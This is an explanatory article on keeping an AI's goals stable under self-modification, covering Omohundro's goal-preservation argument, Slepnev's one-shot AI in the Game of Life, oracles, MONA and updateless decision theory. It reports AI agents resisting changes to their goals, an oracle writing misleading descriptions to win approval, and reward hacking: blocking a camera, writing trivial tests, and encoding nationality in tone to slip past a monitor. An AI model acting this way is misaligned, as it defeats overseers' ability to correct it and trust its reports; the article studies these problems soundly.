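# One-shot AI designs and the problem of keeping an AI's goals stable

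## What goal stability and self-modification are

An AI has goal stability if its original goal still governs what happens after the AI changes or replaces itself. Self-modification means that an agent rewrites its own code or builds another agent to act in its place, and either step could fail to preserve the goal. Both concepts belong to agent foundations, the part of AI safety research that studies mathematically what it means for a machine to pursue a goal. Researchers there care about goal stability because a machine that can improve itself may go through many versions, and its designers write the goal of only the first. One proposal for keeping the goal fixed is the one-shot AI, a program that computes one output, has it carried out, and halts.

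### The agent loop

In the usual model, an agent acts, receives an observation from its surroundings, revises its beliefs and acts again. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) write the action at step t as a_t and the observation that follows it as e_t, so the agent's past is a string a₁e₁a₂e₂ and so on. A policy is a rule that takes any such string and returns the next action.

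To pursue a goal through the loop, the agent needs a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent should prefer. It also needs a prior, the probabilities it assigns, before observing anything, to the ways the world might be. From these it can compute each action's expected utility, which is the average of the utilities that might result, weighted by their probabilities. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility.

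Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a chess program's utility is the number of games it wins, and it is about to play ten games against a stranger. Its prior gives a 70% chance that the stranger is weak and a 30% chance that he is strong. A bold opening would win nine of the ten games against a weak player and one against a strong player. A cautious opening would win six against a weak player and five against a strong one. Bold play therefore has an expected utility of 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 = 6.6, and cautious play 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 = 5.7. The program plays boldly and loses the first game. Bold play loses to a strong player nine times in ten but to a weak one only once in ten, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the stranger is strong rises from 30% to about 79%. Over ten further games, the expected number of wins is now about 2.6 for bold play and 5.2 for cautious play, so the program switches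 to cautious play.

The loss changed the program's beliefs and its choice of opening, but not its utility function, because no part of the loop can modify that function.

### An agent that can rewrite itself

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the gap between this picture and real machines with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees through a screen and affects through a controller. Because he is outside the game, he can treat himself as fixed and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect and is made of the same stuff as the rest of it. She can therefore change herself, and Demski and Garrabrant ask how she could be sure she won't change her original goals in the process.

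Everitt and colleagues model self-modification by giving every action two parts. One part affects the world, and the other selects the policy that will choose the next action. The initial policy π₁ chooses only the first action, which installs π₂. Policy π₂ then chooses the second action, which installs π₃. An agent that never modifies itself is the special case in which every action keeps the current policy. An agent can also change its future policy by accident, as when a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer.

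Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, thought it hopeless to forbid a capable system from modifying itself. In a 2008 conference talk, whose transcript was published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he considered locking the system out of its own machine code and giving it a kind of revulsion at changing itself. He suggested that a system with this revulsion might build proxy agents to run the computations it could not run itself. The definition of self-modification therefore has to cover replacement as well as rewriting. If the old program leaves its own code untouched but launches a new program that takes over, the question about the goal is the same.

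### Omohundro's argument that an agent will protect its goal

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) gives the standard reason for expecting goals to survive. An agent that chooses by expected utility will use its current utility function to compare a future in which that function stays the same with one in which it has changed. A later version with a different goal will usually do less for the current goal, so the agent has reason to prevent the change. Omohundro's example in the talk is a malicious arsonist who persuades a book-loving agent to adopt the goal of burning books. The altered agent would work against books for the rest of its existence, and the book-loving agent can foresee this.

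Omohundro allowed for exceptions. An agent might have a utility function that refers to its own stored utility function and rewards a change in it. It might delete parts of a very large function to save storage. Or it might adopt a taste for revenge, even against its own interests, and show it to an opponent as a deterrent. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he added cases of duress. He calls the utility function a system's "most precious part" but expects a defeated military system to accept a partial change of goal over destruction. The main argument still holds, since in most of these cases the agent gives up part of its goal because the alternative is worse by that same goal.

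The words "with the function it has now" are important. Suppose the chess program could rewrite itself to value wins at checkers as much as wins at chess. Without the change, it expects to win about 52 of the next hundred chess games by playing cautiously. The rewritten version would split its time, winning 26 games of chess and 40 of checkers. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three ways a designer could set up the calculation, each leading to a different answer about whether to make the change.

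| How the program evaluates the rewrite | Value if it declines | Value if it accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its present utility function, foreseeing how the new version will play ("realistic") | 52 | 26 | Declines |
| By whichever utility function is in force afterwards ("hedonistic") | 52 | 66 | Accepts |
| By its present utility function, assuming it will go on playing as before ("ignorant") | 52 | 52 | Indifferent |

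Everitt and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the hedonistic program is to install a utility function that returns the maximum whatever happens. The ignorant program may wreck its goal by accident, since it has no reason to avoid doing so. For the realistic program, they prove that if the initial policy is optimal, every later policy the agent actually installs will also act optimally by the original utility function, as Omohundro had argued informally. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reduces the conditions for this to three: the agent evaluates future scenarios by its current utility function, it can predict how a modification will affect its later policy, and the utility function does not itself favor modifications. Some ordinary learning algorithms don't meet all three. For example, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, fails the second.

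Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, doubt that rationality requires even this much. They accept that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, but deny that an agent makes any error in dropping one. Suppose Marian intends to paint a wall blue over two days, and will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She doesn't press it. On their view she makes no error, because she paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and stops on the second, after she has lost it. A critic on the forum LessWrong replied that Marian errs when she decides not to press the button, because she still has the goal then and her choice will defeat it.

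The critic seems right about these agents, but mostly because of how they are defined. An agent that maximizes expected utility in Omohundro's sense scores the whole future with its current utility function, so it will press the button. Everitt and colleagues themselves call the good performance of realistic agents nearly tautological. The dispute does show that an agent can have a goal in some looser sense without scoring the future this way, so someone has to choose to build that in.

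### An agent without one coherent goal

Omohundro's argument assumes an agent that has a utility function. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2022) accepts that an agent organised around a fixed goal will resist changes to it, but points out that this does not explain why any agent would be organised that way. Humans mostly are not. Their goals change over the years, they often welcome the change, and they have still become far more capable than other apes.

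A machine could have three goals: to win at chess, to keep its battery full, and to answer its operator's letters. Each minute it picks one at random, with some weighting, and that goal directs everything it does for the minute. (NARS, a reasoning system by the computer scientist Pei Wang, stores goals in a pool and draws on them by priority in a loosely similar way.) Which goal the machine has reason to protect depends on which one is in control. The calculation that Omohundro describes might favour deleting the other two goals during a chess minute, but deleting chess during a battery minute. If the machine finds a way to rewrite itself, the goal in control at that moment can become permanent, and the machine will then guard it as Omohundro predicts. The designers put in a mixture of three goals, but chance determines which one becomes permanent.

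Omohundro argues that inconsistent preferences waste resources, so a self-improving system will tend to remove them. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and pay for every leg. A machine whose controlling goal changes from minute to minute risks similar waste. According to an old theorem in economics, an agent that can never be exploited this way behaves as if it maximised some utility function.

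The strength of this pressure in practice is disputed. nostalgebraist's human example counts against it, while its defenders reply that the machine would have a reason to preserve each passing goal while pursuing it, whatever its other goals favoured. Even at full strength, the pressure leads only to some consistent function. The machine might combine its three goals into a weighted sum as a compromise, or it might delete two of them while pursuing the third. Goal stability also requires the original goal to keep governing the machine, and it is hard even to say what this machine's original goal was.

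### A motive without a method

An agent with one coherent utility function and every reason to protect it still has to tell harmless changes to itself from harmful ones. Omohundro said in his talk that subtly altering the goal could spoil the system's behaviour for its entire future, so the system will want to study itself closely before changing anything. How it should judge a change is a further problem. Everitt and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the agent knows what each modification will do, and they list removing that assumption as a next step.

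Small errors can matter a great deal here, as Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) showed in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*. They took the same model and relaxed the requirement that the agent always find the best action. Their agent may fall short of the best by up to a small amount ε at each decision. It also discounts the future, so that utility one step later counts only γ times as much, with γ below 1. If each step yields at most 1 unit of utility, the most that an agent can ever collect, counted from any given step, is 1/(1 − γ). In the worst case, the value lost by step t through self-modification is

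ε / γ^(t−1), up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ).

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and an error in choosing of ε = 0.01, the agent can lose at most 10 units of utility. The loss can reach about 1.7 units by step 50 and all 10 by step 67. It can grow this large because the agent discounts the future. At step 1, a rewrite that will lose 1.7 units at step 50 seems to lose only 0.01, which is within the agent's normal error. An agent that chooses without error does not deteriorate in this way, even if its beliefs or utility function are slightly wrong or it has the wrong discount rate, because it keeps refusing rewrites that it judges to be bad, and its judgment is nearly correct.

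These are worst-case figures for an agent that can rewrite itself without limit and that no human can correct. Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would do so badly. But their result shows that Omohundro's motive for keeping a goal does not guarantee that an agent will keep it, because their agent has that motive in full and can still lose its goal.

An agent has most to gain from rewriting itself to be much more intelligent, but such rewrites are also the hardest to check, because the agent can't predict in detail what a more intelligent version will do. If it could, it would already be that intelligent. One answer is to require proof, as in the Gödel machine described by Everitt and colleagues. This design, by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite improves its expected utility. Demski and Garrabrant treat trust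 in a more capable replacement as an open problem, partly because Löb's theorem in mathematical logic limits what a reasoning system can prove about the reliability of systems at least as strong as itself.

Around 2010, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute where Demski and Garrabrant later worked, had this difficulty at the top of his list of theoretical problems. A decision theory is a rule for getting from beliefs and preferences to a choice. Yudkowsky wanted a reflective decision theory, one that could reason about changing the part of itself that makes the changes. The usual rule compares actions using a procedure that is not itself one of the things compared. If the agent can also replace that procedure, it has to evaluate a new procedure that will in turn evaluate further replacements, including its own.

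Some people on LessWrong didn't think this was urgent. One commenter objected that existing decision theory was good enough to automate 99% of jobs if people knew how to implement it. That may be true, but the objection concerns capability, while Yudkowsky was asking whether the goal would survive. Vladimir Slepnev, another participant, gave self-modification a low priority because he had started to think of an AI as something that takes a single action. This raises the question of whether such a design needs a reflective decision theory at all.

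## The proposal of an AI that makes one decision and halts

Slepnev came to the single-action idea through a toy model he posted on LessWrong in October 2010 as *Imagine a world where minds run on physics*. He put a computer inside a simple artificial universe, gave it a goal for the state of that universe, and worked out what it would do. Like Emmy in Demski and Garrabrant's illustration, the computer is made of the same stuff as everything around it, so changing the computer is the same kind of action as changing anything else.

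### A computer in the Game of Life

The universe is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change together, one step at a time, by a fixed rule. Slepnev's example was the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell is on or off and has eight neighbours. Alex Flint (2021) gives the rules in *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*. An on cell stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off. An off cell turns on if exactly three neighbours are on.

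Four "on" cells in a two-by-two square form a block. Each has three neighbours that are on, so all four stay on. No cell outside the square touches more than two of them, so no new cells turn on. A pattern like this, which never changes, is called a still life. A glider is a group of five cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps, and a glider gun is a larger pattern that keeps producing gliders. People have used patterns like these to build logic gates inside the Game of Life, and have used those gates to build a working computer.

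Slepnev's computer has a register, where its program writes a result, and actuators, which act on the rest of the grid according to what the register holds. The actuators might be a pair of glider guns. Gliders can build things when they collide, so a number that controls how the guns fire serves as building instructions. The program runs for as long as the calculation takes, writes one number in the register and halts. Everything that happens afterwards follows from the rules of the automaton.

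To choose the number well, the program needs a description of the universe, and the computer is part of the universe. A complete description would apparently have to contain a copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on without end. Slepnev avoids the regress by quining. A quine is a program that contains a full description of itself, and the trick behind it also works in English:

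Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction will write out the whole instruction, including the quotation marks. The instruction stays finite because the same words are used twice, once as an order and once as text to copy. Tychonievich (2012) describes quines as relatively straightforward to build. Slepnev's program can similarly store a description of the grid with a gap where its own code belongs, along with a rule for filling the gap. It can then reason about the cells that make up the computer as it would about any others.

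### Searching for a value to return

The program can't run the whole universe forward because it occupies only a small part of it, but it can prove theorems about it. Its axioms include the rules of the automaton and the starting state of the grid. Slepnev adds what he calls the coupling axiom, under which whatever value the program returns will appear in the register and drive the actuators. The program can then look for a proof of a statement such as "if I return 5, the universe will eventually be empty". When it finds a proof that some value brings about its goal, it returns that value.

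The program is deterministic, so it will return one particular value, and every statement about what happens if it returns another value has a false premise. In standard logic, a false premise implies anything. Slepnev had addressed this problem a few months earlier in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, using Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. In his version, an agent that returns 1 gets $1,000,000 and an agent that returns 2 gets $1,000. The agent has access to its own code and the code of the world. It searches for some time for proofs of the form "if I return A, the payoff is U", then returns the A with the largest U it has found.

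Suppose the agent could prove that it will not return 2. It could then prove that if it returns 2, it gets a billion dollars, because a conditional with a false premise is true. Since a billion is more than a million, it would return 2, and what it first proved would be false. If the axioms are consistent, the agent will not find such a proof. It finds only the two sensible statements and returns 1, which makes the premise of the better one true.

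### Three goals

Slepnev's first example of a goal is self-destruction. The universe is empty except for the computer, and the program looks for a return value that will eventually leave the universe completely empty. The guns and anything they build along the way must also disappear. If the actuators are flexible enough for such a value to exist, the program finds it, returns it and halts, and the computer later disappears.

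The second goal is to fill the universe with copies of some still life, such as the block. This is the Game of Life's version of the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Blocks need a gap of at least one cell between them, because a cell with a fourth "on" neighbour goes off, so each block takes up nine cells. A universe of 30,000 by 30,000 cells that wraps around at its edges has room for at most 100 million blocks. A computer left in place on 3,000 by 3,000 cells would take up the room of a million blocks, so the best value to return is one that also gets the computer dismantled, unless removing it would lose more blocks than it gained. In an infinite universe there is no largest number of blocks, so Slepnev has the program look for a high rate of production instead. No influence can travel faster than one cell per step, so the number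 of blocks can grow at most with the square of the time.

In the third case, unlike the first two, the program doesn't have complete information about what is in the universe. A rectangle contains an unknown still life, and the goal is to move that still life 100 cells to the right and change nothing else. The computer has no sensors, and Slepnev wrote that he was surprised to conclude that it would build some.

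The program has to commit to one value before anything has touched the rectangle. A fixed volley of gliders that shifts a block neatly may shatter some other still life. To work whatever the rectangle contains, that value has to produce a device that does different things to different patterns. The pattern therefore has to affect the device, so the device has sensors, whatever it looks like. Slepnev imagined a very slow spaceship that could "smell" the cell touching its nose and then move or stop according to its own program. The device might also blast the pattern with gliders and examine the debris, or do something that no human would recognise as looking. Nobody has to write sensing into the goal or the first program, because any plan that works includes it.

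The Game of Life may not allow such delicate work. Slepnev warned that exploring it is risky, because nothing in it corresponds to conservation of energy and a clumsy collision may set off a huge explosion. Flint later posed a much larger version of the problem, in which the designer sets the cells in one corner of an enormous grid, the rest start at random, and the whole grid should look like a smiley face after a very long time. Life hobbyists took up the practical side, which is mostly clearing away the debris that a random region settles into. One of them, Dave Greene, reported in late 2021 that a machine for clearing it looked much more likely than a year before, although nobody had fully proven the technology.

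Richard Kennaway, a commenter, found a case in which Flint's task is impossible. If the opposite corner happens to contain the same pattern turned upside down, and the rest of the grid is empty, the grid will always look the same upside down because the rules treat all directions alike. It can therefore never become a smiley face, which looks different upside down. Flint responded by asking only for a pattern that works for at least 99% of the possible starting states. Slepnev's third example avoids the difficulty because a still life does nothing until something hits it. But a program with less information about its surroundings will often find no value that is certain to work, and will have to use one that is likely to.

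### The recipe as a formula

In the comments under his post, Slepnev gave a general recipe that allows for this. The designer writes software that can find the best value of a utility function. The designer then supplies the function, a prior about the state of the universe and a quined description of the machine, attaches actuators that are only just powerful enough, and has the software output one action. Written out, the rule is

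a* = argmax over a in A of Σ_w P(w) · U(w given a)

- A is the set of outputs the program can produce, here every number that fits in the register, and a is any one of them.
- w is one complete way the universe might be at the start, including its laws and the computer itself.
- P(w) is the probability that the prior gives to w.
- "w given a" is the whole history that follows if the universe starts as w and the program outputs a.
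- U is the utility function, applied here to that whole history.
- Σ_w means that the program adds up the results for every possible w, and "argmax" picks the output with the highest total. That output is a*.

The program carries out a* and halts. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the unknown still life is a block with probability 60%, a beehive (a six-cell still life) with probability 30%, and something else with probability 10%. Utility is 1 if the pattern ends up in the right place with nothing else changed, and 0 otherwise.

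| Output | If it is a block | If it is a beehive | If it is something else | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire a volley that moves a block | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Fire a volley that moves a beehive | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Build a device that tests for both and fires the right volley | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The program chooses the device and then halts, before any evidence comes in. Unlike the chess program in the earlier example, it never revises its probabilities of 60% and 30%, and any learning happens in the device.

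Once probabilities replace proofs, the word "given" must be defined carefully. A commenter on Slepnev's earlier post imagined a world in which the agent receives 1,000 if it returns 1 and 5 if it returns 2. Suppose the agent's method of estimating probabilities makes it nearly certain that if it returns 1, it receives 1, and that if it returns 2, it receives 5. The agent returns 2 and receives 5, which is 995 less than it could have had. Both statements are then true, the first only because its premise is false. Slepnev agreed that such a method could produce only true statements and still ruin the agent's choices. The formula therefore needs "w given a" to mean what the output would really bring about, and believing only true statements does not guarantee that.

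Another misunderstanding concerns what U measures. In a 2012 discussion under the post *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, a commenter called Dmytry asked why the program would not fire a glider into the part of its own memory that defines success and alter the definition. Slepnev, who posted as cousin_it, compared the program to one that looks for a whole number satisfying an equation. Returning some number might cause a glider to hit the computer and rewrite the equation so that the number became a solution. But that number still doesn't satisfy the original equation, so the program rejects it and tries the next. Dmytry was not persuaded and complained that Slepnev had never written the equation down. Slepnev's reply holds if U is a function of the history of the universe, as it is in the formula. If a designer instead defined success as a certain reading in the computer's memory,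 altering that memory to give the reading would count as success.

None of this is practical as it stands. A register of 1,000 cells can hold about 10³⁰¹ different values, and Slepnev described his earlier proof-searching agent as "all completely impractical". The model is meant to show what such a program would choose if it could finish the search.

### Nesov's version

One commenter on the 2010 post noted that the devices in the three examples would probably be mere machines, since none of the goals is complicated enough to require intelligence. The idea of a device that is itself an AI came up in Slepnev's exchange with Vladimir Nesov, another decision theorist on LessWrong. Slepnev had observed that his computer's values never seemed unstable, even though it might take itself apart for materials. Nesov replied that this was true only because the model defines the action as the result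 of an undisturbed calculation, which in effect rules out tampering with the program.

Slepnev granted that the program needs some undisturbed time at the start, since no AI has much of a chance if someone destroys it while it is loading. But its one action might be to build another AI with the same utility function and better protection. The new AI could also understand things that the first did not, presumably including time. The first has no concept of time because it only looks for an output that suits the starting state of the universe. Slepnev thought that such a machine would actually build a successor like this if someone ran it in the real world.

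Nesov then put the idea in its most general form, writing that an AI can be thought of as a "one-decision construction" that observes nothing and outputs the program to run next. In this version, the one-shot AI is the first program, and whatever its output builds or launches is its successor. The glider guns are no longer needed, because the output is code and the designer can arrange for a computer to run it.

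By Nesov's account, this arrangement takes three problems off the designer's hands:

- Knowledge of physics. The designer doesn't have to work out the laws of nature in advance, since designing a successor that can cope with them is the first program's job.
- Physical protection of the AI's hardware. The designer has to keep the first program safe only until it halts. How the successor is to survive in the open is for the first program to work out.
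- Self-modification. The first program never rewrites itself. If the successor is going to change its own code, the first program has to take that into account when it designs the successor.

The designer still has to make sure that the first program produces a highly optimised successor, and Nesov argued that this is the difficult part.

The successor can also build another program. In the 2012 discussion, the commenter Eugine_Nier objected that Slepnev's program was not quite a general AI, because it took no input from its surroundings. Nesov answered that it could build a machine that did. When Eugine_Nier objected that this new machine could not modify itself, Nesov said that the machine could build a third, based on what it had observed. A line of such machines can learn and change even if each one stays the same while it runs. Tamsin Leake, whose QACI plan revived the design in 2023,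 also expects a one-shot AI's single action to be "likely itself an AI".

Slepnev gave self-modification a low priority because of this idea. Replying to Yudkowsky under the post *Friendly AI research and taskification*, he described the AI he had in mind "for now" as a "one-action construction". He added that this took care of goal stability "pretty much automatically", though he was not sure it would satisfy Yudkowsky's needs. Yudkowsky agreed with Nesov's criticism, and Slepnev answered that he did not yet understand the reply but would think about it more.

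## How a one-shot AI differs from oracles, short-horizon training and policy selection

Four other ideas are easy to confuse with a one-shot AI. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Short-horizon or "myopic" training produces an agent that acts many times but pursues only near-term results. Under updateless decision theory, an agent decides in advance how it will respond to whatever it observes. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) score a program by the future that results when its environment runs it and possibly alters it.

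| | Decisions | What the goal covers | What happens to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot AI | One | Everything that follows the output | A machine carries it out |
| Oracle | One per question | Varies with the design | People read it |
| Myopically trained agent | One per step | The next step, or the next few | The agent carries out each step |
| Updateless agent | One choice of policy, then one action per observation | The whole future | The agent carries out each action |
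| Program chosen by Orseau and Ring's formula | One choice of starting program, which may then act many times | The whole future, weighted by time | The environment runs the program |

### Oracles

*Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. It may answer thousands of them, and a person reads each answer and decides what to do about it. A one-shot AI's output instead goes straight to actuators or to a computer that executes it.

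A designer could add a reader to approve or reject a one-shot AI's plan, but this would be a weaker safeguard than it seems. The one-shot formula scores each output by the whole history that follows, including the reader's reaction. If the reader would reject a plan when it is described honestly but approve it when the description is misleading, the misleading description has the higher expected utility. The same worry applies to any oracle whose goal extends to what its readers do next.

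Armstrong's simplest answer, in *Simpler, cruder, virtual world AIs*, is to end the AI's goal at a set time T. The operators confine the AI until T, reward it only for what happens before T, switch it off at T and look at its output only afterwards. To enforce the limit, they can define an event that erases the output by T, and multiply the AI's utility by 1 if the event happens and by 0 if it doesn't. Its expected utility then depends only on futures in which nobody reads the output, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. The operators also have to resist looking early, because the AI has a reason to influence them if they might step in before T.

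Armstrong admits that the scheme works only if its assumptions hold exactly. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the AI can hand over either of two solutions to an engineering problem, each worth 10 to it before T. The second also contains a passage that would persuade its readers to do something worth 1,000 to the AI after T. If the AI gives no weight to events after T, it is indifferent between the two. If it gives them a weight of one in a million, the second solution is worth 10.001 and the AI chooses it. Any positive weight, however small, would lead to the same choice, because adding the passage doesn't reduce what the solution is worth before T.

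He suggests shortening the output, erasing the record of the run, or designing the reward so that the AI has to give up some of it to work out a manipulation. He concedes that these additions spoil the idea's simplicity. Another of his schemes, in which the AI reports a numerical estimate, is more robust to small mistakes because the AI can manipulate its readers only through the last few digits.

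Like Armstrong's oracle, a one-shot AI stops at a definite time, but its goal covers the period after it halts, which Armstrong tries to exclude. The designer wants the AI to give full weight to what happens in that period, and switching it off does not reduce that weight.

### Myopic training and MONA

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a reward and acts again, and training pushes its policy towards a high expected total. With rewards r and a discount factor γ, the quantity that training tries to maximise at step i is

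r_i + γ·r_{i+1} + γ²·r_{i+2} + …

An agent trained this way may find a strategy that earns a high reward but that its designers would not want, which researchers call reward hacking. Some hacks take several steps, in which an early action earns little by itself but makes a later reward easier to get.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, remove the incentive for such strategies by dropping every term after the first. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent maximises only

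r^I_i + r^A_i.

Here r^I_i is the immediate reward, and r^A_i is the approval of an overseer, who estimates, without seeing the outcome, how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look useful to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent with this objective has no incentive to control any state or reward after the current step, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them.

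Farquhar and colleagues' simplest test, Camera Dropbox, builds on an example of Armstrong's. An agent on a grid gets a reward of 1 for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 at every step. The episode ends when a camera detects a block going in. There are two blocks, and the designers want the agent to deliver only one. Suppose delivering one block takes 10 steps, for a total reward of 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. If the agent first pushes a block in front of the camera, it can deliver both, which earns 2 − 0.25 = 1.75 even if this takes 25 steps. An agent that plans far enough ahead therefore blocks the camera. Under MONA, blocking the camera brings no immediate reward, and the approval, which they calculated from the behaviour they wanted, gives the agent no reason to do it, so the agent delivers one block. When they lengthened the planning horizon again, the agent went back to blocking the camera.

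The other two experiments used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash in two-step tasks. In both, ordinary training and MONA used the same feedback.

In the first experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a piece of software and then wrote the code. Its reward depended on how many of its own tests the code passed. A second model checked the tests for correctness but not for coverage. Over ten runs, ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests, and code that passed them but did badly on a separate set of good tests. Models trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

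In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues had rigged the data so that the right answer matched the applicant's nationality every time, but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrite. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but questioned the same figures when the applicant was English. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality caught almost nothing. When the experimenters changed only the nationality, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not.

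The choice of approval mattered a great deal. In one variant, Farquhar and colleagues based it on results: a frozen copy of the model finished the task, and approval depended on the decision it reached. The hidden signalling came back, even though the agent was still optimising only one step. Approval also has to be informative. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirmed the original contrast from the published data, with hacking in 91.5% of ordinary runs and none under MONA with perfect approval. But in small pilot runs with an overseer model that had to learn what to approve, the best version did not hack but mostly failed to do the task, and did what its designers wanted only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with perfect approval.

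Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for present systems, because they think it's better to try monitoring first. Using it also means giving up good strategies whose value no overseer would see, such as the Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar still present the method as an alternative to making overseers stronger.

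A one-shot AI is the opposite of this in almost every way. It takes one step, and its utility function covers everything that follows. It also judges that step by its predicted results, the kind of judgment that brought the hacking back in the loan experiment. MONA could not help, because it doesn't prevent hacks that need only a single step, and a single step is all a one-shot AI takes. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to keep each step small enough to evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than one that could do unacceptable damage, but a one-shot AI's single step may be to launch a successor that runs for centuries.

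Training with a short horizon also doesn't guarantee how the trained agent will behave. Farquhar and colleagues note that MONA removes the incentive to hack over several steps, but that a model may still do so if it has picked up the tendency elsewhere. Slepnev's program has no gap between its objective and its behaviour, because it calculates its output directly from a utility function that the designer supplies. But if that function is wrong, an overseer has no second step at which to disapprove.

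### Choosing a whole policy at once

Updateless decision theory has much more in common with Slepnev's proposal. Wei Dai, another LessWrong contributor, described it in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, though he did not yet use the name, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. Dai's agent keeps its original probabilities instead of revising them after each observation, as an ordinary agent would. It chooses the output that, as a response to the input it received, would lead to the best results across all the ways the world might be.

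The two approaches lead to different choices in counterfactual mugging, which Nesov had introduced a few months earlier. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. In Dai's version, the agent starts with $100.

| | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
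|---|---|---|---|
| The agent would pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| The agent would refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

When the coin lands heads, an agent that updates on this compares losing $0 with losing $100 and refuses to pay. Dai's agent pays because it still compares the average payoffs over both outcomes of the coin toss.

In this first version, the agent still chooses separately for each input. That can fail when several copies of it have to coordinate. Suppose two copies receive the inputs 1 and 2, cannot communicate, and win a prize only if one answers A and the other B. Neither copy, considering only its own input, has a reason to prefer either letter. Dai's revised version, UDT1.1, has the agent choose a complete map from inputs to outputs, such as "1 gives A, 2 gives B", and then look up its own input in it. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the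 expected utility of a map f as

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E).

E is one possible history of everything the agent has preferences about, U(E) is the utility of E, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent follows f. The agent finds the best map f once and never has to calculate an expected utility again.

If there is at most one possible input, the map has a single entry and the calculation is equivalent to the one-shot formula. But an updateless agent keeps running and applies its map to each observation, whereas a one-shot AI halts. However, a one-shot AI that launches a successor in effect also chooses a policy, because the successor's code determines how it responds to what it sees. A one-shot AI that wanted money and halted before Omega's coin toss would build a successor that pays. The successor would need only the instruction to pay, and wouldn't have to accept Dai's theory.

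A commenter on Dai's post proposed nearly this arrangement. On receiving an input, the agent would work out what output its creator would have listed for that input in a giant table of the best outputs, given unlimited time to compile it. A reply suggested calling this "pass the buck" decision theory. The whole table would be too large to store, since observations of just 300 bits would need about 10⁹⁰ entries, so a real creator would have to write a program that computes entries as needed.

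Updateless reasoning is also relevant to stability. An agent using causal or evidential decision theory, the two most common, refuses Omega's request when it comes, but would see the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. As LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains, an agent whose earlier and later judgments conflict in this way has an incentive to modify itself. Dai's agent has no such incentive in this case. A one-shot AI makes no later judgments, but its successor will, and whether they conflict with the first program's depends on how the first program builds the successor.

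### Scoring a program by the future it leads to

Orseau and Ring wanted a definition of intelligence for agents that belong to the same world they act on. Most earlier definitions had placed the agent outside, like Alexei at his screen. They moved the agent's code and memory into the environment, where other things can alter them, and then had the environment do the agent's computing as well. Their final formula is

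π* = argmax over π₁ in Π^l of V(π₁), where

V(π₁…π_{t−1}) = Σ over π_t of ρ(π_t | π₁…π_{t−1}) · [γ_t · u(π₁…π_t) + V(π₁…π_t)].

- π₁ is the starting program, and Π^l is the set of programs at most l bits long.
- π_t is what occupies the program's place at step t. Orseau and Ring allow it to take in the whole environment after the first step.
- ρ gives the probability of each next state, based on what the designers know about the world.
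- u gives a utility between 0 and 1 to the history so far, and γ_t is the weight of step t. The weights add up to 1.

The second line is recursive because the value of a history includes the value of every way it might continue. V(π₁) expands to a weighted sum of utilities over time, averaged over all the futures that might follow from π₁ according to their probability. This is the one-shot formula with a starting program in place of the output a and the weighted sum in place of U.

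Orseau and Ring also use the Game of Life as an illustration. The starting program fills a square of cells, and utility is 1 at every step while a certain pattern inside the square, its "heart", survives. Gliders may come in from outside and destroy the heart. The best starting program is the one whose heart is expected to last longest, and if the square is large enough, that program may have to learn about its surroundings and react to them. As in Slepnev's example of the unknown still life, the goal doesn't have to mention learning.

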